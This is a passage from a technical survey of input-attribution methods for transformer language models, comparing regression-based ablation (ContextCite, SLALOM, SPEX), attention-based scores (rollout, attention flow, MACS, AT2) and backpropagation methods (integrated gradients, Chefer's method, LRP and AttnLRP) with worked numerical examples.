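3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
4. Use the lasso to predict the converted probabilities from which sentences were present. The coefficients are the scores.

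The method weights all the random selections equally, regardless of how close they are to the original. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, it used only 32 model calls for a passage of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, as a linear regression assumes.

Normally, 32 results are too few to fit 98 coefficients, but it can work here because the lasso assumes that most coefficients are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of calls needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. They also found that few sentences typically matter, but they counted a sentence only if removing it *alone* at least doubled or halved the answer's probability. This test misses redundant sentences for the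 same reason that leave-one-out does, so the true number may be higher, particularly in news articles that repeat their main points.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the method fails when many sentences contain the same information. The size of the problem is easy to work out for the idealised case in which any one of several mentions is enough. The last column assumes a plain regression on all subsets with equal weight, before the lasso shrinks the coefficients further:

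| Number of sufficient mentions | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Equal-weight regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

A random selection leaves out all ten mentions once in 1,024 draws on average. The chance of at least one such draw is about 3 per cent in 32 calls and 22 per cent in 256. Without one, the regression's data contain no evidence that the mentions matter.

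Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few of the random deletions and checking how well the regression predicts their effects. This should catch the problem when there are three mentions, since one deletion in eight removes them all. It would probably not catch it with ten, because the deletions set aside would also leave at least one mention in place, and the regression would correctly predict that nothing changes.

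ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of random deletions less well for individual words than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because an answer depends on many words at once, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) still uses the same regression for token attribution, again with fewer deletions than there are items to score.

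### Do LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs?

Deiseroth and colleagues say they left LIME and SHAP out of their main comparison because these methods require several hundred thousand forward passes, but they don't explain where the number comes from. It would be about right for exact Shapley values on a prompt of 18 or 19 tokens, which has 262,144 or 524,288 subsets. For the 144 patches of their images, the number of subsets has 44 digits, so computing exact values is infeasible.

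In practice, researchers use far fewer samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 when they timed LIME, and *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) used 5,000 each for LIME and Kernel SHAP. That is still around 32 times the 154 passes that AtMan needs for a prompt of 153 tokens, so the objection to running these methods on a large model is partly justified. But the stated number is too high by a factor of at least 40, and ContextCite shows that a regression can be useful with fewer passes than AtMan if scores for sentences are enough.

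Although 5,000 samples is a common choice, it may leave a lot of noise in the Shapley estimates for tokens in a long prompt. A sensible check is to repeat the sampling and see whether the ranking changes.

### Can a sum of scores describe a transformer?

LIME, SHAP and ContextCite all approximate the output by a sum with one term per token or sentence. Leemann and colleagues argue that such a sum is the wrong kind of formula for transformers. Their proof uses a prompt of one repeated token, so every position has the same value vector in the first layer. Attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average is that same vector, however many copies there are. The same holds in each later layer. A transformer therefore gives the same output for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect", whereas a sum would change with every copy. This means no transformer can match an additive formula on all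 prompts, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof leaves out position information, which real models have and could in principle use to count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that undoing the softmax for every possible prompt would be too hard for networks of reasonable size, and they support this with an experiment. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which are small transformers by present standards, on short texts generated from ten words with fixed weights, so that the correct answer was the sum of the weights. The transformers' outputs stayed nearly constant when "perfect" was repeated, while simple networks without attention learned the sum reasonably well. For BERT and GPT-2, the word's Shapley values were above its true weight of 1.5 in short sequences and below it in long ones.

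This is an obstacle to learning how the *data* work from an attribution, but it matters less for explaining one output. The proof concerns an exact fit on all prompts up to the maximum length, while LIME and ContextCite need only a sum that roughly fits the subsets of a single prompt. The proof also relies on repeated tokens, so we can't use it to estimate the error for a prompt with few repetitions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that sums generally fitted well for sentences. The error has to be measured case by case, and it is likely to be largest where a prompt has repeated tokens.

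### SLALOM

Leemann and colleagues propose a different formula, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model or SLALOM. It gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s (which has nothing to do with the cosine similarity above). They designed it for classifiers that choose between two labels, such as a positive and a negative review. The predicted log odds of the positive label are

F = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

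So the prediction is a weighted average of the values, and the importances determine the weights through a softmax, as in an attention head. In one film review, the word "the" had a positive value but a very low importance. It would count as mildly positive on its own, but almost any other word outweighs it.

SLALOM can represent redundancy. Take two copies of a word with value 4 and importance 3, among ten filler words with value 0 and importance 0:

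| Copies present | Predicted log odds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 2.67 |
| 0 | 0 |

Removing one of the two copies lowers the prediction by 0.53, but removing both lowers it by 3.20. Adding up one fixed score per copy cannot reproduce both drops.

SLALOM is less suited to words whose meanings depend on each other. It takes a weighted average of token values, which always lies between the smallest and the largest, so if "not" and "bad" both have negative values, it can't make "not bad" positive. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases or clauses.

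To test the formula, they removed up to ten random tokens from reviews and predicted the change in the output. The more accurate of their two fitting procedures had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next-best method. That procedure fits SLALOM to texts with a limited number of tokens removed at random, much like those in the test, so some of the advantage may come from the choice of samples instead of the formula. In a test that used only the tokens' ranking, SLALOM and Kernel SHAP did equally well on average. The second number therefore seems to help more with predicting how much the output will change than with finding the most important tokens.

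With 5,000 samples each, SLALOM took 2.0 or 3.8 seconds per text, depending on the fitting procedure, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for Kernel SHAP. Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers, though Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to a classifier built on a 7-billion-parameter model. They did not focus on text generation.

### Scoring combinations of tokens

One can also keep the sum and add terms for combinations of items. For two items, a is 1 if the first is present and 0 if not, and b is defined likewise for the second. If either item is enough, the output is a + b − ab. If both are needed, it is ab. The coefficient of ab is −1 for redundant items and +1 for items that are needed together, so it distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley values.

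The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. *ProxySPEX* (2025) puts the limit of one earlier framework at about 20 features. *SPEX* (2025) reaches around 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations have much effect, and finds them with a sparse Fourier transform. The transform rewrites the output as a weighted sum of terms, each of which switches between +1 and −1 whenever one adds or removes a token in its group. The Fourier terms keep small random variations in the output small, whereas coefficients like the −1 and +1 above can amplify them. SPEX can then convert the fitted terms into Shapley values or coefficients for products such as ab.

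An attribution of this kind is a list of scored token groups, and a long list is harder to display as highlights on a text than one score per token. But it can record relationships that single scores lose. In Sun's fact-checking example, it could score the match between the two mentions of "Rodney" as well as each mention.

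## Attribution read from attention weights

Every method described so far runs the model many times. Reading attention weights takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed them when it produces its answer. A head's weights also look like an attribution, with one positive number per token and a total of one. But if a head at the last position of the burger prompt gives "burgers" a weight of 0.7, that does not necessarily mean "burgers" accounts for 70 per cent of "fries".

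One problem is that attention weights leave out the value vectors. A token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times its value vector. In the row with weights 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, if the value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 2, the contributions have lengths of about 0.07, 0.52 and 0.07. Tokens 1 and 3 then contribute about the same amount, although token 1 has twenty times the weight.

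As noted earlier, a large weight on "and" in a later layer may reflect information that came from "burgers", and some information bypasses attention through the skip connections. The weights also don't depend on the target, so the same row applies to both "fries" and "salad". *Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives the example of a model that predicts "cat" with probability 0.5 and "dog" with probability 0.4. The model would probably attend to tokens relevant to both, whichever word it then produced. And because weights are never negative, they can't show that "French" made "pizza" less likely.

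*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how little attention weights can reveal about whether a model will obey an instruction. Models were told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction got 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 per cent when it obeyed. The words "Do not" got 0.6 per cent in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so a few heads may have behaved differently.

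### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently in their experiments.

They did not test transformers. In most of their models, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention step then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

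To test the first premise, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDB, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, all the correlations were below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out had a higher correlation with each other, by more than 0.2 on average, so noise in those two measures can't fully explain their low correlations with attention. But Kendall's correlation counts every pair of words equally. The average IMDB review in their data has 179 words, most of them probably irrelevant, and disagreement about the order of irrelevant words also lowers the correlation.

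To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and changed only its attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights fell mainly on "waste", and those found by the search fell mainly on "was". The predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with either set. Shuffling the weights changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace conclude that highlighting "waste" is misleading, because "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible.

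This conclusion assumes that the vector at each position represents only the word there. But the network reads in both directions, so its vector at "was" may contain information from "waste", and the altered weights may still have drawn on "waste" through another position. Jain and Wallace's results suggest such mixing. When they tested a simpler model in which each vector depends only on its own word, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on IMDB and from 0.17 to 0.84 on one question-answering task. Transformers mix information in every layer, so the problem should be at least as serious for them.

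The second premise is also too strong when the text is redundant. If a passage mentions Ankara twice, moving attention from one mention to the other leaves the answer unchanged, but the original weights could still correctly show which mention the model used.

Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If attention is informative, removing the largest weight should change many decisions that removing a random one doesn't, and the reverse should almost never happen. They call the result "tentatively positive" for single weights. But in many cases neither removal changed the decision, and these cases can't show whether the largest weight mattered more. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention*,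 they also found that gradients predict the effect of removing a weight better than the weight itself does.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A model learns to compute these weights together with everything else it learns, so it couldn't necessarily have produced an arbitrary set inserted afterwards. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that a single model could attend to the wrong words throughout a dataset and still predict well.

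Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore used adversarial training to look for alternative attention weights. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the adversarial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the conclusion depended on the dataset, the model and the definition of explanation. Their reply weakens the argument from altered weights, but it doesn't remove the low correlations or show that a high weight identifies an important word.

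### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for the mixing and the skip connections while still using only attention weights. For each layer, they average the weights over all heads into one table W. To account for the skip connection, they add the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own information. They then halve the result so that each row sums to one again:

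A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers. For a model with L layers, the attribution is the row of the last position in

A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

As an example, suppose a two-layer model processes the three tokens "eat", "burgers" and "and". In layer 1, "eat" attends only to itself, "burgers" attends to "eat" and itself with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and "and" attends to the three tokens in order with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The rows of A₁ are (1, 0, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). In layer 2, "and" attends to the three tokens with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so its row in A₂ is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The score for "burgers" is the sum of two paths. The path through the position of "burgers" contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the path through the position of "and" contributes 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, for a total of 0.4.

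| Scores for the last position | eat | burgers | and |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Attention flow | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Rollout doubles the score of "burgers", because most of what layer 2 read from "and" had reached that position from "burgers" in layer 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small encoder that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They compared its scores with those obtained by replacing one word at a time with an unknown-word marker. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights of the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The raw weights of the first layer, where little mixing has happened yet, reached 0.69, nearly matching rollout through all six layers. On a larger sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients, the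 correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout corrects for mixing, but it still leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the target. It also assumes that the skip connection always carries half of the information, and it weights all heads equally.

### Why attention flow is costly

The last row of the table comes from attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's second method. It treats each entry of the matrices as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from the last position to a given token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the two paths to "burgers" carry min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.1 and min(0.8, 0.4) = 0.4, for a total of 0.5. The scores need not sum to one, because the method calculates each token's flow separately.

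With two layers, the paths to a token share no pipes, so adding them up is enough. In a deeper model they do, so finding the largest possible flow requires an optimisation algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema say this takes d²·n⁴ steps for d layers and n tokens, compared with d·n² for rollout. For 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about a million billion steps instead of 32 million, and doubling the length of the prompt multiplies the steps for flow by sixteen. Chefer, Gur and Wolf left flow out of their experiments for this reason in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), and so did Deiseroth and colleagues in their tests of AtMan. On the verb task, flow did about as well as rollout in the last layer and better in the middle ones.

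### Rollout in a model that generates text

Abnar and Zuidema analysed only encoders without a causal mask, and they warn that the mask would bias both methods towards the first tokens. The bias arises because the first token can attend only to itself and so keeps any share that reaches it, while every other token passes part of its share to earlier positions. If three tokens spread their attention evenly over everything they can see, rollout from the third token gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24 after two layers. After 32 layers, the first token has more than 99.9 per cent. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for the number of tokens each position can see before applying either method.

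Deiseroth and colleagues tried rollout on a decoder and got a different artefact. When they used it to explain descriptions of photographs, large scores were concentrated on the last two image patches. They suggest that the causal mask may cause this, but the bias that Abnar and Zuidema describe would favour the *first* patches. Another possibility is that the model gathers information about the picture in the last patches, since only those can draw on all of it.

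On average, 43.6 per cent of rollout's relevance fell on the objects people had marked. The objects covered 56 per cent of the image on average, so spreading relevance evenly would have scored higher. Ignoring the last patch improved the score but left that part of the image unexplained.

Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that rollout was designed for encoder classifiers. To make it depend on the target, they appended the target to the prompt and collected the attention at the target's own positions. This may have put rollout at a further disadvantage. A decoder predicts each token from the position before it, so the attention at a one-token target's own position plays no part in predicting that target.

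### MACS: the strongest link in every layer

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, blame rollout's poor results on deep decoders on its summing over all paths, which lets many weak signals add up to noise. Their method, the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score or MACS, uses only the direct attention from the last position to each input token. For an input of N tokens, it does the following each time the model generates a token:

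1. In every head, add up the attention on the words generated so far and give each input token an equal share, 1/N of the sum, on top of its own weight.
2. In every layer, keep the largest resulting value for token i over all heads, m′ᵢ.
3. Add a floor: mᵢ = α·m′ᵢ + (1 − α), with α = 0.8.
4. Multiply the values of mᵢ from all layers to get Cᵢ.
5. Subtract the mean of all the Cᵢ and divide by their standard deviation. The result says how far a token stands out from the others at this step.

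The multiplication is meant to give high scores to tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. The floor keeps every factor at 0.2 or above, so a single layer in which no head attends to a token can't reduce its score to zero.

Lan and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 350 questions about short passages, using Llama 3.1-8B. They measured how well the scores placed the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

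| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.601 |
| Without step 1 | 0.600 |
| Mean over heads instead of maximum | 0.570 |
| Minimum over heads | 0.443 |
| No floor (α = 1) | 0.546 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.599 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.599 |

Taking the maximum helps, which suggests that a few heads carry most of the useful signal. Step 1 makes no difference. Lan and colleagues suggest that the answers may have been too short for it to matter, but it could have had little effect anyway, because it adds the same amount to every input token in a head. That amount is at most 1/N, or about 0.006 for a passage of average length.

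The results for α cast doubt on the role of consistency. Compare a steady token, whose largest weight is 0.5 in each of three layers, with an uneven one, whose largest weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0:

| α | Steady token | Uneven token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.169 |
| 0.2 | 0.729 | 0.768 |

At α = 0.8, the steady token ranks first. At α = 0.2, the order reverses, as it would if the weights were simply added (1.5 against 1.8). As α shrinks, the ranking approaches that of a plain sum. Since MACS did equally well at 0.2 and 0.8, its accuracy probably depends little on the multiplication. Lan and colleagues did not test a plain sum, which would settle the question.

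Their scores are also somewhat inflated, because for each question they computed the score at every step of the generated response and reported the best one, which requires knowing the right answer. In 98 per cent of cases, the best step came before the model began to write the answer. So the attention may reach the right place early, but a user would still have to guess which step to look at.

By the same measure, MACS did better than AtMan and rollout, and it slowed generation less. But it doesn't address mixing. If an early layer copies "Ankara" to a neighbouring position and the last position reads it from there, the direct link from the last position to "Ankara" may be weak in every layer. Lan and colleagues leave open how attention consistency relates to the effect of removing a token.

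### AT2: learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* settles the question of which heads matter by measurement. Its method, AT2, gives each head h in each layer l a coefficient θ and scores a token as

sᵢ = Σ θ_lh · a_lh,i

where a_lh,i is the head's attention weight on token i, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For a sentence, the method adds up the weights of its tokens. If all the coefficients are equal, the score is just average attention, and this is where the training starts.

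The training data come from random ablations, as in ContextCite. For each example, AT2 masks a random half of the tokens, on average, and records the probability p that the model would still generate its original answer. (An appendix speaks of setting the attention *scores* to zero, which presumably means the weights, since a score of zero would leave the token visible.) The predicted effect of an ablation is the sum of sᵢ over the tokens that remain. Training adjusts the coefficients to minimise

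−corr( Σ sᵢ over the remaining tokens, log(p / (1 − p)) )

where corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation across the ablations of one example. The loss averages this over many examples, so the same coefficients have to work for all of them.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes per model. That many passes would be enough for 2,000 attributions with ContextCite at 32 passes each, or 250 at 256 passes. After that, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass per attribution, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. The initial passes are worthwhile for a company that explains thousands of answers from one model, but not for someone who wants to examine a few.

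The evaluation of AT2 used news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. One measure was how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences. The other was how well the scores predicted the ranking of random ablations by their effect. On both measures, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's regression with many ablations, and consistently better than average attention or gradients. Average attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked well. So that model's attention weights did contain information useful for attribution, but it was lost when averaging over all heads.

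Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned for tokens also worked for sentences.

The second measure resembles AT2's training objective, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that neither measure tests whether the answer is correct. A further experiment by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry partly addresses this. On questions that require combining two passages from a larger set, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and let the model answer again. Its answers improved more than when they chose the passages by average attention or by the regression with 32 ablations.

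AT2 may handle redundancy better than the regression. If ten sentences about Ankara all attract attention from the trusted heads, each gets a positive score, even though removing any one of them changes nothing. But AT2 can't score interactions, so it wouldn't show that the sentences are interchangeable. Its scores also have no fixed scale, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. They can rank the sentences of a passage, but they don't measure how far the answer's probability would fall without them.

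### A single head for extractive answers

If a few heads carry most of the signal, one may be enough for a narrow task. Basu and colleagues tried this for extractive answers, which the model copies word for word from a passage. They took the heads that most affected these answers when overwritten and chose the one whose attention was most concentrated within the passage. In Vicuna-7B, this was head 30 in layer 18.

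Their method, AttnAttrib, looks up where this head attends as the model generates each answer token. It selects the sentence with the highest attention weight each time, ranks the selected sentences by that weight, and returns the top few as the source. It requires no training or additional forward pass.

Basu and colleagues chose the head using about 1,000 artificial examples and applied it unchanged to established question-answering datasets. Reading its attention weights found the marked source more often than asking the model to cite its source, picking the sentence most similar to the answer, or using gradients. The approach also worked for Llama-3-70B. Basu and colleagues did not compare it with AtMan or ContextCite. It is also unclear what the head would show for an answer that paraphrases the passage or draws a conclusion from it.

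Such heads point to the answer in the passage even when the model is answering from memory. To study these cases, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer with something implausible, such as a dash, so that the model would ignore it. When they increased the attention to the replacement in the most important layers, the model gave the replacement as its answer 92 per cent of the time. Attention to those tokens can therefore determine the answer, but the unmodified model attended to them without using them. To find out whether the model used a sentence that such a head points to, one still has to suppress the sentence and see whether the answer changes.

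## Attribution by backpropagation

Unlike attention weights, the result of a backward pass depends on the target, and one pass scores all tokens at once. But backpropagation methods infer a token's score from how the model computed the output, without running the model with that token removed.

### Gradients and saturation

The function f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 2x₂ has the output 1 + 1 = 2 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.5.

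The gradient is 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. A slight change to x₁ has no effect, because min(x₁, 1) stays at 1 as long as x₁ is above 1. But setting x₁ to zero would halve the output. This is called saturation, where an input matters but its gradient is zero because its effect has levelled off.

Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 0 and 1. This turns a rate of change into a contribution, but an input with a gradient of zero still gets a score of zero.

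Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, also looks at inputs other than the actual one. It starts from a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 after that. Its average is 1/3, so x₁ gets a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

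| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, setting the input to zero | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row shows how much the attribution depends on the baseline. The function doesn't change between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 3, so x₁ gets zero attribution. The results for both baselines are correct, but each explains the change in output from a different starting point. For text, a common baseline is a vector of zeros, which isn't the embedding of any word. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly for this reason. A user who doesn't already know the right answer has no criterion for choosing a baseline.

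In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a few points, each of which needs its own backward pass. With 20 evenly spaced points, the score of x₁ is 0.9 instead of 1.

Saturation also occurs in the softmax. If a head gives "Ankara" an attention weight of 0.999, the gradient of that weight with respect to its own score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Lowering the score slightly barely changes the weight, though lowering it a lot would shift the head's attention to other tokens. Saturation does not affect the gradient through the value vector of "Ankara", so the token's overall attribution need not be zero.

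A token's embedding is a vector, so its gradient is also a vector. The plain gradient method uses the length of this gradient as the token's score, so the score is never negative. Input times gradient uses the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which can be negative.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy and can differ widely between nearly identical inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found in *AttnLRP* that neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients solved the problem in large transformers.

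### Chefer's method

AtMan's main rival in the paper by Deiseroth and colleagues is a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which uses gradients to make attention rollout depend on the target. They described it in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* and published a simpler version in 2021. The simpler version works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to every attention weight.
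2. Multiply each weight by its gradient and set negative results to zero.
3. Average the results over the heads of each layer and add the identity matrix for the skip connection.
4. Multiply the matrices across the layers, as in rollout.

Suppose the attention weights in one row are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and their gradients for the target "fries" are −1, 2 and 4. The products are −0.705, 0.518 and 0.14. Setting the negative product to zero gives the row 0, 0.518 and 0.14. Token 1 gets the most attention, but its entry is zero because attending to it makes "fries" less likely. The target "salad" would have different gradients and therefore a different row.

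The gradient also takes into account the value vectors, which rollout ignores, because changing an attention weight affects the output through the value vector that the weight multiplies.

The original version multiplies the gradient by a relevance score from the backward procedure described below, instead of by the attention weight. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer and colleagues later found that omitting the relevance scores made the results more faithful in cross-attention layers, where one part of a model attends to another.

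Chefer's method discards negative products, so it can't give a token a negative score. In the pizza example, AtMan could show that "French" counted against the completion, whereas Chefer's method could at most make it look unimportant.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the output instead of asking how it would change. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. It treats the target's logit as an amount of relevance and passes it back layer by layer, giving each input of a layer a share in proportion to its contribution. If input i contributes zᵢⱼ to output j, and output j holds relevance Rⱼ, then

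Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ] · Rⱼ

For example, if an output of 2 is the sum of 3 and −1 and has a relevance of 2, the two inputs get relevances of 3 and −1, which still add up to 2. This follows the conservation rule, under which the relevance in every layer should add up to the logit.

The shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to an output of 0.1, and the output has a relevance of 1, the inputs get 30 and −29. Implementations therefore add a small number, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero.

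A function with a single input passes all its relevance to that input. In the example with min(x₁, 1) + 2x₂, the output of 2 splits into 1 for each term, and the minimum passes its share to x₁. So x₁ scores 1 even though its gradient is zero.

Arras and colleagues show that an ordinary backward pass can compute LRP scores if certain quantities are treated as constants. For example, at x₁ = 3, min(x₁, 1) equals x₁ × 1/3. Holding the 1/3 fixed leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient 1/3 instead of 0, so input times gradient gives 3 × 1/3 = 1. LRP is then input times gradient on a modified model. On BERT-base, this method ran nearly twice as fast as the software by Achtibat and colleagues.

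### Where transformers strain the conservation rule

The softmax is a problem because it produces positive weights even if all its inputs are zero. With three scores of zero, each weight is 1/3, and none of it can be attributed to the scores. Some older variants of LRP still distribute all the relevance among the scores. The next step may then have to divide by a score of zero, which makes the relevances extremely large. In an example about Mount Everest by Achtibat and colleagues, two such variants produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵, while their own method, AttnLRP, produced relevances between −4 and 4.

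AttnLRP lets part of the relevance disappear at this point. If xᵢ is an attention score, sᵢ its weight after the softmax, and R′ᵢ the relevance that reaches the weight, the score gets

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

This is input times gradient for the softmax alone. In the row with scores 2, 1 and −1, if the first weight receives a relevance of 1 and the others receive none, the three scores get 0.589, −0.259 and 0.035, which add up to 0.365. The other 0.635 goes to a constant term, so it never reaches a token.

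When a model multiplies attention weights by values, or queries by keys, it computes both factors from the prompt. Assigning the product's full relevance to each factor would double the total, so AttnLRP assigns half to each. This equal split is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero.

Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, such as its standard deviation. Doubling the vector barely changes the result, so input times gradient is close to zero and almost all the relevance is lost. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the divisor as a constant, which lets the relevance pass through. Achtibat and colleagues keep this rule and show that it follows from a Taylor approximation around zero.

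Ali and colleagues also treat the attention weights as constants. The resulting method, CP-LRP, accounts for what a head read but not for why it read from those positions.

| Step | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | Half to each | Everything to the value |
| Softmax | Input times gradient, with some relevance lost | No relevance arrives |
| Query times key | Half to each | No relevance arrives |
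| Layer normalisation | Divisor held constant | Divisor held constant |

Suppose a head copies "Ankara" from the passage because the question mentions Newport County. CP-LRP gives all of the head's relevance to the position of "Ankara". AttnLRP sends half through the attention weights, so the words in the question that directed the head to "Ankara" can get a share. This seems closer to how the model found the answer, but the equal split is a convention and doesn't measure how much each part mattered.

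Achtibat and colleagues tested attribution methods by removing tokens in order of their scores and tracking the output. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in these deletion tests.

### Disagreement with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) treats LRP as an approximation of leave-one-out that takes less computation. The two methods give identical scores in a purely linear model. The paper argues that in transformers, AttnLRP's rules for products and for the softmax both make the scores differ.

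They illustrate the problem with products by multiplying 2, 3 and 4. The result is 24 regardless of the order, but the halves end up in different places:

| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's rule, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP's rule, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

This violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. You et al. tested the principle on a small attention model trained to classify handwritten digits. The model has no softmax, so it can multiply queries, keys and values in either order without changing its output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each input. Integrated gradients satisfied the principle, giving identical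 scores for both orders, but those scores correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out.

In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so a user won't get two sets of scores for the same model. The example still shows that the split is arbitrary. The value gets half the relevance, while the query and key share whatever is left of the other half after the softmax, only because the model multiplies the query and key first.

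The softmax rule has a different weakness, since it relies on a local linear approximation. When several scores are large and similar, the weights are nearly flat, and small changes are a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. CP-LRP skips the softmax, so comparing it with AttnLRP shows roughly how much harm the softmax rule does. You et al. made this comparison on BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, using short sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. They obtained the leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time.

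| Correlation with leave-one-out | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
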